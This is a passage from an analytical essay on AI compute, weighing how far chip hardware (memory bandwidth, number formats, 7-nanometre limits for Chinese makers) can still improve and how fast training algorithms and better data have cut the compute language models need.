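Matrix units are circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, which saves transistors because many multipliers share the same control circuits. Some waste remains, and Ho and colleagues estimate that the H100 uses about ten times as many transistors for each 16-bit operation as the multiplier itself needs. The chip has 80 billion transistors that switch up to 1.83 billion times a second, and it does 989.4 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or one for about every 148,000 transistors. Many of those transistors serve other purposes, so the paper assumes that about a third are there for 16-bit arithmetic. That leaves about 49,000 per operation, compared with 4,800 for the multiplier.

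Further specialisation could therefore save at most about 10x, and nobody knows how much of that a practical chip could achieve. Specialisation also makes a chip less flexible. Huang made this point against Google's TPUs, which he described as narrower than Nvidia's chips. He told Patel that researchers who invent a new kind of attention or model need a chip they can program freely. Removing the general circuits to save transistors may make the next good algorithm harder to use.

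Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. If half of a model's parameters are zero, in a pattern the chip supports, the chip can in principle do the work in half the time. With three-quarters at zero, the gain would be 4x, but each step removes more of the model. Chip specifications can therefore list a higher "sparse" speed beside the "dense" one. The H100's 989.4 trillion operations per second is the dense figure. Mixture-of-experts models already get a similar saving from the algorithm. DeepSeek-V3 leaves about 94% of its parameters unused for each token, on chips with no special support for this. Counting that saving as both algorithmic efficiency and a hardware gain would count it twice.

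### Larger systems and faster memory

Linking more chips helps mixture-of-experts models because each chip holds fewer experts and can serve more users with each one. Linking nine times as many chips, 72 instead of 8, raised output per chip by less than 3x at best. At high speeds per user, batches are so small that eight chips can handle the work, so the other 64 add little. A bigger system might raise output per chip again, especially for bigger models, but the gain won't be proportional to the number of chips.

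Memory bandwidth has raised the ceiling more dependably. SemiAnalysis says it rises two to three times with each generation, while memory latency, the delay before data starts to arrive, has not improved. This delay matters most when the operator wants maximum speed for one user. In 4-bit form, the model GLM-5 has to fetch about 21 gigabytes of parameters per token, so the eight-chip B200 server's 64 terabytes per second should allow about 3,000 tokens per second. The fastest results with ordinary software were 181 tokens per second with long prompts, on a GB300 system, and 256 with short ones.

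Much of the missing speed is lost to starting, stopping and coordinating thousands of small programs. A software system called TileRT replaces them with a single program that stays on the chip throughout decoding. Running a model in 8-bit form on eight B200 chips, it reached 340 tokens per second with long prompts and 494 with short ones, still only between a fifth and a third of the memory limit of about 1,500. It also serves just one request at a time, and in the long-prompt test its output per chip was about a third lower than that of an ordinary GB300 setup serving several users.

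A different chip design can raise the limit on memory bandwidth. Cerebras builds each processor from an entire wafer, the silicon disc that other companies cut into many chips, and keeps the data on the wafer. SemiAnalysis gives the processor's memory bandwidth as 21,000 terabytes per second, but its on-chip memory holds only 44 gigabytes. GLM-5's 744 billion parameters would fill 372 gigabytes in 4-bit form, so the model would need nine wafers, before any space for users' requests. The design gains a great deal of speed by giving up capacity, and a designer can't make that trade many times.

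Each new chip allows a new round of software gains, but those gains soon run out as the chip ages. Patel and colleagues found that the B200's output doubled at some speeds between October 2025 and February 2026. The older H200, running a mature version of Nvidia's software on a single server, did not improve over the same four months because it was already close to its limit.

### Dettmers and Fu on whether chips still improve

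Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, thinks that nearly all these sources are exhausted. He says in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025) that the performance of graphics chips per unit of cost peaked around 2018. In his view, chipmakers have since added a series of one-time improvements: 16-bit numbers, matrix units, high-bandwidth memory, special circuits for moving data, 8-bit numbers and 4-bit numbers. He expects further changes to improve either speed or memory use at the expense of the other. He says better racks and data centres still help, but thinks those gains will run out in 2026 or 2027.

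Dettmers's reason is that as transistors shrink, designers can fit more arithmetic units on a chip but can't increase the supply of data to them as quickly. He says it would be easy to build a chip with an enormous peak speed that no memory could keep up with. Energy figures collected by Ho and colleagues support him. A 16-bit operation uses roughly 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while fetching one bit from the chip's main memory uses about 5. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore uses about 500 times as much energy as one operation on it.

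Dan Fu, who leads the team that writes low-level chip code at the cloud company Together AI, replied that same month with *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. According to Together AI's summary of the essay, *Research POV* (2025), Fu argues that training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 use only about 20% of the chips' peak speed, and that inference often uses less than 10%. He also argues that today's models were trained on older hardware, so they don't yet show the effect of very large clusters of new chips. Better software and hardware design, including 4-bit training, could improve performance by another order of magnitude, according to the summary.

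Fu's 20% figure is about half the roughly 40% utilisation that developers publish for these two models. The difference probably comes from the number format, because the published figures are measured against the 16-bit peak and would halve if measured against the 8-bit peak.

Fu's tenfold gain is possible on paper. Raising utilisation from 20% to 100% gives 5x, and moving from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers gives another 2x. However, no large run gets near 100%. At 55% utilisation, the total would be 2.75 × 2, or 5.5x, provided engineers could sustain that utilisation at the higher 4-bit speed. For a developer who now uses H100s, the B300's 2.3-fold higher peak would raise the total to about 12.7x. A tenfold gain is therefore possible, but most developers would need new chips to reach it, and they could get the part that comes from better utilisation only once.

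Dettmers is right that number formats have little room left to shrink. Going from 32 bits to 1 takes five halvings, and chipmakers have already made three. His list of one-off features also fits the measurements of linked systems, where a ninefold increase in size gave less than a 3x gain. But his claim that chips have stopped improving goes too far. The B200 has 2.4x the memory bandwidth of the H100, and the B300's 16-bit peak is more than double the H100's. His claim concerned performance per unit of cost, so he could answer that the newer chips cost more, but he gives no price series to settle the matter.

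Dettmers and Fu later debated each other in *The End of GPU Scaling?*, a podcast episode hosted by Turck (2026). Dettmers again stressed the overhead of moving data, while Fu stressed the performance that developers leave unused. These positions are compatible because a developer can be far below a ceiling that is rising slowly. Fu's evidence about old runs doesn't show how much the next chip will improve.

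### The physical limit

Physics allows much more improvement than Dettmers expects, though it doesn't guarantee that engineers will achieve it. Ho and colleagues estimated how many operations a chip of the present type could ever do with one joule of energy. Such chips use CMOS, the standard technology for making processors from silicon transistors. The paper adds the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them:

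energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

Capacitance is the charge a wire takes up per volt. The formula squares the voltage, so lowering it from today's 0.7 volts to 0.1, the lowest value the researchers consider realistic, would cut the wires' energy use by a factor of 49. The other inputs are very uncertain. For example, a 4-bit operation might need anywhere from 30 to 3,000 transistor switches. The researchers therefore repeated the calculation many times, drawing each input at random from its plausible range.

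The paper's central estimate of the efficiency limit is 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> 4-bit operations per joule. The H100 does about 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> 16-bit operations per joule. To compare the two, the paper divides the limit by 16, because it assumes that energy per operation rises with the square of the number of bits. This gives about 2.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> 16-bit operations per joule, or 207 times the H100's efficiency.

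One standard deviation around the 207x estimate is a factor of about five in either direction, so the remaining improvement could easily be as low as 40x or as high as 1,000x. The paper cites a trend in which graphics chips doubled their energy efficiency about every 2.7 years. At that pace, a 207x improvement would take about 21 years. The estimate excludes some unusual designs that could in principle go further, such as chips that recover the energy of each switch or calculate inside their memory.

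The limit is on operations per unit of energy, so a data centre with more electricity can still do more operations. Huang made this argument about China, asking why a country with plenty of power should care about performance per watt. The paper's cost figures partly support him. An H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023, while the electricity to run it at full power for five years costs about $3,000 at American industrial prices. For a buyer who has the power and can get the chips, the extra electricity a less efficient chip uses is a modest expense.

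### What a designer restricted to 7 nanometres can copy

Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing after a length, and smaller numbers mean smaller transistors. Patel said that Chinese factories remain at 7 nanometres because they can't buy the most advanced printing machines, while Nvidia will move to 3 nanometres and below. Huang answered that 7-nanometre chips are "essentially Hopper" and that Chinese factories will move beyond them.

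The table sorts the gains by whether a designer limited to 7 nanometres could use them. The contributions come from the rough split above.

| Source of gain | Share of the 50x | Can engineers repeat it? | Open at 7 nanometres? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finer transistors | 1.75x | Yes, slowly | No |
| Faster memory | 2.4x | Yes, 2–3x per generation so far | Only with access to advanced memory |
| Fewer bits per number | 1.5x | At most 4x left after 4 bits | Yes |
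| Linking 72 chips | up to 3x | Partly, with smaller returns | Mostly, at a cost in power |
| Software and other design changes | about 2.6x | On each new chip | Mostly |

Older factories can make chips that use smaller number formats, because a 4-bit multiplier needs fewer transistors than a 16-bit one at any transistor size. They can also make chips with matrix units and support for sparsity. Huang said that Nvidia would go back to 7 nanometres "in a heartbeat" and use its modern designs there if the world could never add more advanced capacity. Short of that, he thought the research would cost too much, which suggests that copying these gains at older factories is possible but expensive.

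Memory is the most disputed row. Patel said that the most advanced high-bandwidth memory also requires the restricted printing machines, and guessed that China's older HBM2 memory might have almost ten times less bandwidth than the newest kind. Huang denied that the machines were necessary. He said China has plenty of HBM2, and that Huawei can link many chips together with optical connections. Linking chips adds up their bandwidth, so four chips with a quarter of the bandwidth each can match the bandwidth of one better chip. But this takes four chips instead of one, and the traffic between them slows the work. Neither man gave measurements, and Huang was defending sales to China at the time.

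If the rough split is right, a 7-nanometre designer could copy a factor of about 12 of the 50x gain, and the remaining factor of 4.2 would need finer transistors and faster memory. Most of Blackwell's advantage in this one kind of inference could then be copied, as Huang argued. But by the same argument, a Chinese chip of Hopper's quality starts up to 50 times behind in that work and stays there until someone has designed, built and programmed the better system. By then, the leader may have moved on to Rubin, which increases memory bandwidth again in a way the follower can't copy by design alone.

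## Measuring how fast algorithms cut the compute needed, and where the gains come from

A follower stuck with older chips can still look for a training method that needs fewer operations, and the chips' peak speed doesn't limit how many operations this can save. This is the main reply to the hardware-ceiling argument, and Huang made it when he cited mixture-of-experts models and better attention. How strong the reply is depends on how quickly researchers find such methods, and on whether the methods help a developer with little compute as much as one with a lot.

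### The compute-equivalent gain

Suppose an old method needs 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations to reach a certain score on a test, and a new one needs 2 × 10<sup>20</sup>. The new method's compute-equivalent gain is 3, because the old method needs three times the compute to match it. Instead of a test score, researchers often use loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen.

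The gain can change with the score. To reach a higher score, the old method might need 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations and the new one 6 × 10<sup>21</sup>, a gain of 10. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the gain as a function of compute. If the old method uses C operations, the new one matches it with C/f(C), where f(C) is the gain at that size. An improvement is scale-independent if f is the same for every run, and scale-dependent if f grows as runs get larger. When an improvement is scale-dependent, the gain measured on a small run is a poor estimate of the gain on a large one.

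### Two ways to estimate progress

One way to estimate progress is to choose a fixed score and track the least training compute anyone has used to reach it. If the first model to reach a score used 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and another reached it two years later with 4 × 10<sup>22</sup>, the requirement fell 25-fold in two years, or fivefold a year. This method needs few assumptions, but it requires training compute figures for many models, and developers often keep those secret. In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho gives an example of how the estimate can go wrong. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that is a fivefold gain in a month, which would compound to more than 200-million-fold in a year.

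The other way is to fit one equation to many models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters (N) and its number of training tokens (D). They then added time:

loss = E + A/(N × e<sup>aT</sup>)<sup>α</sup> + B/(D × e<sup>bT</sup>)<sup>β</sup>

T is the number of years since a reference date. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because no model can fully predict text. The other letters are constants the researchers estimated from the data. The rates *a* and *b* describe how fast better methods increase the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of text. Since training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, effective compute grows at the sum of these two rates. If better methods doubled the effective number of parameters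 every 24 months and the effective amount of text every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

The researchers gathered more than 400 models from about 200 papers and their own tests, and 231 of them had enough information to use. The models dated from 2012 to 2023, and their losses were measured on Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. After comparing around 90 versions of the equation, they found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of 2.8x a year, with an interval of 1.8x to 5.3x. Anson Ho, the paper's first author, later gave a much wider interval of 1.5x to 64x, based on updated data.

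This result covers only pre-training up to 2023, so it leaves out the reinforcement learning behind today's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

### Estimates since then

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in January 2025 that the yearly gain was about 4x. In the same passage, quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026), he says that every leading company regularly finds "compute multipliers", many of about 1.2x, some of about 2x and occasionally one of about 10x. Four small ones and one medium one in a year would give 1.2<sup>4</sup> × 2, or a little over 4x, if they multiplied fully. Amodei offered no data, though he can see results that outsiders can't. In 2020, his team published an estimate of 1.68x a year.

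Byrnes, who says he has no experience of training language models, suspects that part of the 4x belongs to other factors in the effective-compute equation. Suppose a company buys more chips, its utilisation drops from 60% to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate, and its engineers then bring utilisation back to 60%. Recording that repair as a 1.5x algorithmic gain while also counting the new chips at full value would count the same improvement twice. The same mistake can happen when engineers adapt a model to a smaller number format that only the new chips support. Byrnes adds that 4x a year for seven years would be about 16,000x, which he does not find credible. But Amodei was guessing at the rate in 2025, and he said it had probably risen a lot since 2020, so the seven-year total is a weaker objection than the double counting.

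Other researchers have used benchmark scores instead of loss, and most of them found faster progress. Anson Ho lists their results in his essay for Epoch AI. In December 2025, he and several colleagues estimated with their main method that the compute needed falls about 6x a year, while two other methods in the same paper gave 10x and 20x. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, tracked the least compute needed to reach fixed scores. He found a median of 16x a year, and his overall guess is 20x. Parker Whitfill, Snodin and Becker fitted a statistical model and got 3x.

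| Estimate | Method | Gain per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Scaling law with time, 2012–2023 | 2.8x | 1.8x to 5.3x |
| Amodei, January 2025 | Judgement | 4x | None given |
| Scher, 2025 | Least compute at a fixed score | 16x (overall guess 20x) | 2x to 200x (80%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Statistical model | 3x | 2x to 40x |
| Ho and others, December 2025 | Statistical model | 6x | 2x to 50x |
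| Anson Ho, 2026 | Judgement from all of these | 10x | 2x to 50x (80%) |

The intervals overlap so much that the difference between 6x and 16x deserves little weight. The estimates also don't all measure the same thing. Scher's figure is for catch-up progress, the rate at which the compute needed for an existing capability falls. This rate matters to a developer trying to match last year's best model. Such a developer can learn from the leader's model and sometimes train on its answers, so catch-up progress can be much faster than progress at the frontier, where no better model exists to learn from.

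A single well-documented comparison gives a lower estimate. OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b used about the same training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. According to Anson Ho, this works out to an efficiency gain of 2x to 5x a year.

### Whitfill's objection

The 2024 equation has one time trend for all laboratories, so it assumes that they have equally good methods and data on any given date. Whitfill objected that they don't, and that the differences can bias the result in either direction.

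For example, suppose that ten times as much compute adds 10 points to a score. A large laboratory has ten times the compute of a small one, and its methods are also ten times as efficient, so it leads by 20 points. A researcher who assumes that both use equally good methods will conclude that tenfold compute is worth 20 points. The next year, both laboratories make their methods ten times as efficient, and each gains 10 points. The researcher will estimate an efficiency gain of only 3.2x (the square root of 10) instead of 10x, because 10 points is half of what tenfold compute seemed to add.

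The bias reverses if the small laboratory has the better methods. If it trails by only 5 points, the researcher values tenfold compute at 5 points, so the same 10-point gain the next year looks equivalent to 100 times the compute.

Anson Ho calls the objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" to his own paper, because true growth might be as much as nine times slower than the paper found. A commenter on Byrnes's essay supplied evidence that laboratories do differ this much. Gopher, a 2021 model from Google's DeepMind, used about a tenth of the compute that two families of public models from 2023 used to reach the same score on a common-sense test. A researcher who looked only at those models would conclude that algorithms had become less efficient. Byrnes replies that better data could explain the difference, since DeepMind trained Gopher on about 20 times as much text from books,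 but that unpublished methods or better-tuned settings could also explain it.

### Two large changes and many small ones

Efficiency gains of 10x a year are hard to reconcile with the models' designs. DeepSeek released V3 almost six years after OpenAI released GPT-2, so that rate implies a gain of about a millionfold. But as Anson Ho says, the two models don't look a million times different, even though V3 has mixture-of-experts layers and a different form of attention.

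To look for the missing gains, Gundlach and colleagues first ran ablations. They took a small modern model, reversed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than 2x. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains together, including the one from moving to the modern architecture, gives 21.7x, but the measured total was 7.9x. Amodei's small multipliers may also produce a smaller total gain than their product when a developer combines them.

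The team then trained models of many sizes to see which gains grow with compute. Before 2017, many language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time and carry a running summary forward. The Transformer, which replaced the LSTM, uses attention instead. Ten times as much compute cut the avoidable part of the loss by about 14% for an LSTM and about 19% for a Transformer. This difference is small for one tenfold increase but accumulates with each further one.

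To match the loss of a Transformer trained with about 10<sup>15</sup> operations, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute, and this rose to 29 times for a Transformer trained with about 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. (The first version of the paper gave 6.3x and 26x.) The gain therefore grew by a factor of about 2.5 for each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute. Extended to 2023 training runs of about 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, this trend gives a gain of 352x for the switch to an early Transformer.

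The other scale-dependent change was a correction to how developers divide their compute between model size and data. A 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on bigger models. With ten times the compute, they would use about 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that parameters and text should instead grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each, and demonstrated it with a model called Chinchilla. The older advice came from small experiments and does little harm in small runs. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, correcting it cuts the compute needed by a factor of only about 1.2 at 10<sup>20</sup> operations, but 3.7 at 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup>.

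| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7x | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6x | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360x | 100% |

The shares are calculated on a log scale because the gains multiply. "Everything else" includes a 2x gain from mixture-of-experts models, a figure the team took from other papers. The 8-month halving time implies a total gain of about 22,000x, so this accounting leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

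### How one invention can look like yearly progress

Suppose a developer switches from LSTMs to Transformers once and never improves its methods again, but trains a larger model every year. Its advantage over an LSTM of equal quality keeps growing, because the Transformer's gain grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a mixture-of-experts Transformer, trained with ever more compute along the historical trend, would appear to improve by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs. They calculate that the same models have a constant 2x gain over ordinary Transformers, so they show no yearly improvement by that comparison.

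A yearly rate may not hold as a forecast for a developer whose compute stays fixed, because part of the trend comes from larger training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) uses figures from the first version of the paper to estimate the difference. Between 2017 and 2025, developers whose training runs grew along the historical trend saw a measured efficiency gain of about 21,400x, doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10<sup>18</sup> operations, the gain was 155x, doubling about every 13 months, and almost all of it came from the switch to Transformers.

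The 2024 equation could not have detected this reliably. Ho and colleagues tried versions in which the benefit of extra compute changes over time, and these fitted the data nearly as well as the one they chose. Larger models were also mostly newer, so statistics alone can hardly separate the effect of size from the effect of time.

### Objections to the two-change explanation

The experiments were tiny by current standards. The final runs took three days on eight V100 chips, a model Nvidia introduced in 2017, and the largest Transformer had 29 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues had to extend their trend lines over about five orders of magnitude to reach 2023 training runs, so a small error in the slope becomes very large. If the difference between the two slopes is 25% smaller or larger than measured, the total gain could be anywhere from 485x to 35,860x. Anchoring the lines differently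 gives a range of 17x to 2,160,000x. The first version of the paper put the total at 6,930x, twice the revised estimate.

The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM, because researchers have spent years finding good settings for large Transformers and very little time on large LSTMs. If better settings would make LSTMs improve faster with size, the Transformer's extrapolated gain would shrink.

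A different complaint is that the paper tests too few ideas. The commenter who brought up Gopher lists well over a dozen techniques from recent Chinese models that the experiments don't cover. One is Muon, a newer rule for updating a model's parameters during training, which the commenter credits with a gain of about 2x by itself. Another is latent attention, DeepSeek's way of shrinking the key-value cache. One of the paper's researchers replied that both techniques, along with reinforcement learning, are important but outside its scope, because its purpose was to explain an estimate that ends in 2023. That is a fair answer, but it means the paper's results don't show whether small inventions have added more since then.

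Reinforcement learning may be the largest omission. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that early reasoning models gained as much on science and mathematics tests as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have given them. But these models write far more tokens for each answer, which takes more compute.

Forethought, however, points out that the paper treats the 2x gain from mixture-of-experts models as the same at every size, while two later studies found that it also grows with compute. One put the gain at 7x for 10<sup>22</sup> operations and the other at 20x for 10<sup>20</sup>. These estimates differ widely, but if either is right, even more of the progress depends on size, and mixture-of-experts models, one of Huang's two favourite examples, are worth most to the developer with the most chips.

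The claim that two changes produced most of the gain is more robust than any of the totals, because it held for every variation of the slopes that Gundlach and colleagues tried. But it is based on loss on a fixed kind of text, a measure that misses almost all of another source of progress.

### Better data

Developers can also reach a given score with less compute by choosing better text to train on. Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better data accounts for most of what others call algorithmic progress. Developers used to train on raw web pages. They now filter those pages heavily, pay experts to write new material and have models generate more. Surge AI, a company that supplies such data, had revenue of over $1 billion, according to Anson Ho. Millidge makes an exception for some recent work, including latent attention and Muon, but he attributes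 progress from 2022 to 2024 largely to bigger models and more data.

Dwarkesh Patel has since tested this himself. He and a co-author, Han, published the results in September 2026 in Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data*. They collected one public training recipe and one public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of the two. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers used a trained classifier to pick the most useful pages. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple choice.

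At 10<sup>19</sup> operations, six years of better data gave a gain of 12x (1.51x a year), and six years of better recipes gave 3.7x (1.24x a year). Changing both together gave about 15x (1.57x a year), well short of the 44x expected if the two gains were independent. The gains from data and recipes therefore overlap, as did those in the ablations.

This is consistent with the Transformer result because Patel and Han's oldest recipe was already a Transformer, so their experiment didn't include the biggest architectural change. They also scored the models on questions, while Gundlach and colleagues measured loss. Better training data helps a model answer exam questions much more than it helps it predict arbitrary web text, so a study based on loss won't capture most of the benefit.

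The efficiency gain from data depends heavily on the test used to measure it. In the same experiment, the Pile, which includes medical papers, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Such material may help little with simple questions in everyday English, but it could be very useful for other work. A developer who picks text to suit one set of benchmarks will therefore measure a large efficiency gain that its users may not notice.

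Gains from better training data may also shrink as models grow. Developers of a small model must choose its text carefully because it can learn only a limited amount, whereas a large model can take in mediocre text and still learn from the good parts. Forethought cites a study which found that filtering helps at small scale but that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. If that holds generally, filtering favours developers with few chips, unlike the Transformer's growing advantage, which favours those with many.

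### Distillation

Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, appears to produce the largest savings. Anson Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a small copy of Google's language model BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters, and training it took about 3% of BERT's compute. Comparing the two training runs gives a gain of more than 30x, with slightly lower quality.

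But somebody had to train BERT first. If training BERT took 100 units of compute and distilling the copy took 3, producing the copy from nothing took 103. Estimates of progress usually count only the 3, which is right for a follower who can use an existing teacher model but leaves out most of the compute the field as a whole needed. Distillation also can't advance the frontier the way a new training method can. If the largest run so far used 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a better method would let its developer reach new capabilities with the same amount of compute, whereas distillation mainly reduces the compute needed for existing ones.

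Byrnes and one of his commenters disagree about whether distillation gives a continuing gain or only a single jump. The commenter argues that small models improved sharply when developers first distilled them, and have since improved only as fast as their teachers. Byrnes replies that this is enough to produce a trend. A developer might need 100 billion parameters to reach a given level of skill by distilling an old teacher, but only 40 billion with a new and better one. The compute needed for that level of skill then falls each time the leading developer releases a stronger model.

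He uses this to explain a separate finding by Gundlach and others that the price of running a model of fixed quality falls about 3x a year because of better algorithms. If Byrnes is right, the follower's gain continues for as long as the leader keeps improving and the follower can get at its models. The gain would then depend partly on the leader's chips. (A later section looks at how far Chinese developers have relied on American models.)

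### A check against the price of GPT-2

In 2019, OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week, at $8 per chip-hour. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported in January 2026 that nanochat, his small open training project, could beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests for about $73, in just over three hours on eight H100s. Willison (2026) reproduces his figures. The cost fell by a factor of about 600 in seven years, or 2.5x a year, which means it halved every nine months.

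That looks similar to the 8-month halving in the 2024 paper, but it is measured in dollars, so it also includes the effect of cheaper hardware. Byrnes suggests a way to split the 600x, and the table converts that split into yearly rates.

| Source of the saving | Byrnes's guess | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computing power | 6x | 1.29x |
| Better learning algorithms | 5x | 1.26x |
| Tuning to the hardware | 2.5x | 1.14x |
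| Better data | 8x | 1.35x |
| Together | 600x | 2.5x |

He chose these numbers to see whether his account could fit the total, so they are not measurements. The hardware figure is based on a known trend of about 30% more computing power per dollar each year. The tuning figure is plausible for a first attempt from 2019.

Algorithms and data together come to 40x, or about 1.7x a year. This is close to the 1.57x that Patel and Han measured at a similarly small scale, and the rates for algorithms alone, 1.26x and 1.24x, are even closer. The agreement somewhat supports Byrnes's split, because he published it seven months before their experiment. Direct evidence that data matters here also came in March 2026, when nanochat contributors switched to a newer public dataset and training time fell from 2.76 hours to 2.02.

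Both results are far below the 10x a year that Anson Ho considers most likely. Some of the difference must come from gains that small pre-training runs miss, including those from reinforcement learning, distillation and expert-written data, and those that appear only in large runs. The rest could be error in the higher estimates, for the reasons Whitfill gave. Nobody has published an experiment large enough to measure how much each contributes.

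Small models can also show very fast progress. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied a public contest to train a model with 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup, or about 6.5x a year. But the contest measures time, so a speedup from using the chip better counts as much as one from a better algorithm. Byrnes notes that one entry became 9% faster just by moving to a newer version of PyTorch, the software library that runs the training. METR also warns that training a model this small probably differs a great deal from training one with 100 billion parameters or more, the scale at which a follower would need the compute savings.

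## Judging how long algorithmic gains can continue

Past rates show how fast researchers have cut the compute needed for a given result, but not how long they can keep doing so. For a fixed goal, the cuts must eventually end. If reaching a certain score takes 10<sup>25</sup> operations today and the requirement falls tenfold every year, it would reach a single operation after 25 years. Researchers can move on to harder goals, which give them more operations to save, but each goal still has a minimum. Some people expect the cuts to go on without end, while people who accept a limit disagree about whether it is close or still far away.

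Even a large remaining gain could be used up soon if progress is fast. The table shows how many years a remaining gain would last at three yearly rates: 1.6x, which comes from small models trained on fixed data; 2.8x, which Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024; and 10x, which Anson Ho now thinks most likely.

| Remaining gain | At 1.6x a year | At 2.8x a year | At 10x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 4.9 years | 2.2 years | 1 year |
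| 1,000x | 14.7 years | 6.7 years | 3 years |
| 1,000,000x | 29.4 years | 13.4 years | 6 years |

### Problems with a proven limit

For some problems, mathematicians have proved how far algorithms can improve. Suppose a program sorts a list by comparing two items at a time. A list of *n* items can start in *n*! different orders (*n* × (*n* − 1) × ... × 1), and the program has to identify which one it was given. Each comparison has two possible results, so no comparison is guaranteed to rule out more than half of the remaining orders. The program may therefore need log<sub>2</sub>(*n*!) comparisons, which grows roughly as *n* log *n*.

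No method that sorts by comparing items can guarantee to sort a million of them in fewer than about 18.5 million comparisons. Comparing every pair would take 500 billion. Merge sort, which John von Neumann devised in 1945, never needs more than 19 million. That improved on comparing every pair by a factor of about 26,000 and left at most another 2.5% to gain.

Even this limit applies only to programs that compare items. If the items are whole numbers in a known range, a program can put each one straight into its slot without comparing it to the others. A proof can therefore rule out better methods of one kind without ruling out better methods of another.

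Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in training, has a wider gap. The standard method for two *n* × *n* matrices takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to do it in about *n*<sup>2.81</sup>, and later researchers have brought the exponent down to about 2.37. The answer has *n*<sup>2</sup> entries, so no method can take fewer than about *n*<sup>2</sup> steps. For matrices with 10,000 rows, *n*<sup>2.37</sup> is about 30 times *n*<sup>2</sup>, and nobody knows how much of that gap can be closed. The methods with the lowest exponents also have such large overheads that nobody uses them in practice.

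Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson compared 113 families of algorithms in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021). About half had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved so much that people could use them in entirely new ways. Because improvement varies so widely, the history of algorithms in general is a poor guide to any one problem, including training language models.

### Why nobody knows the limit for learning

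A proof like the one for sorting needs an exact description of the task. "Learn to write good software" isn't exact, and the compute it takes depends on patterns in the training data that nobody can fully describe. Researchers can estimate the loss that even a perfect model would have, but they can't work out from this how many operations it takes to reach that loss.

Simple arguments give lower limits on training compute that are too low to be useful. If a method has to do at least one operation for every token it reads, training on DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens would require at least about 1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations. The real run took about 200 billion times as many. Even this limit isn't a true minimum, because a better method might need fewer tokens.

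Human learning is a more informative comparison, and Tom Davidson and his co-authors at Forethought use it to estimate how much further algorithms can improve. In a 2020 study for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith thought that 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second would probably be enough to match the brain. If a person takes thirty years, or about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, to become an expert, that learning could be matched with about 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A training run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations uses 1,000 times as many. If the resulting model is no better than an expert, training could become at least 1,000 times more efficient, and more than that if the brain's way of learning can itself be improved on.

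The brain figure could easily be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, which would put the remaining gain anywhere from 10x to 100,000x. The weakest assumption, though, is that thirty years of learning accounts for all the compute a person needs. Evolution shaped the brain that a child starts with over hundreds of millions of years, and nobody knows how much compute it would take to find an equally good starting point. Including that search might erase the human advantage. The comparison therefore makes it less likely that algorithmic gains will soon reach a limit, but doesn't rule it out.

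### Diminishing returns

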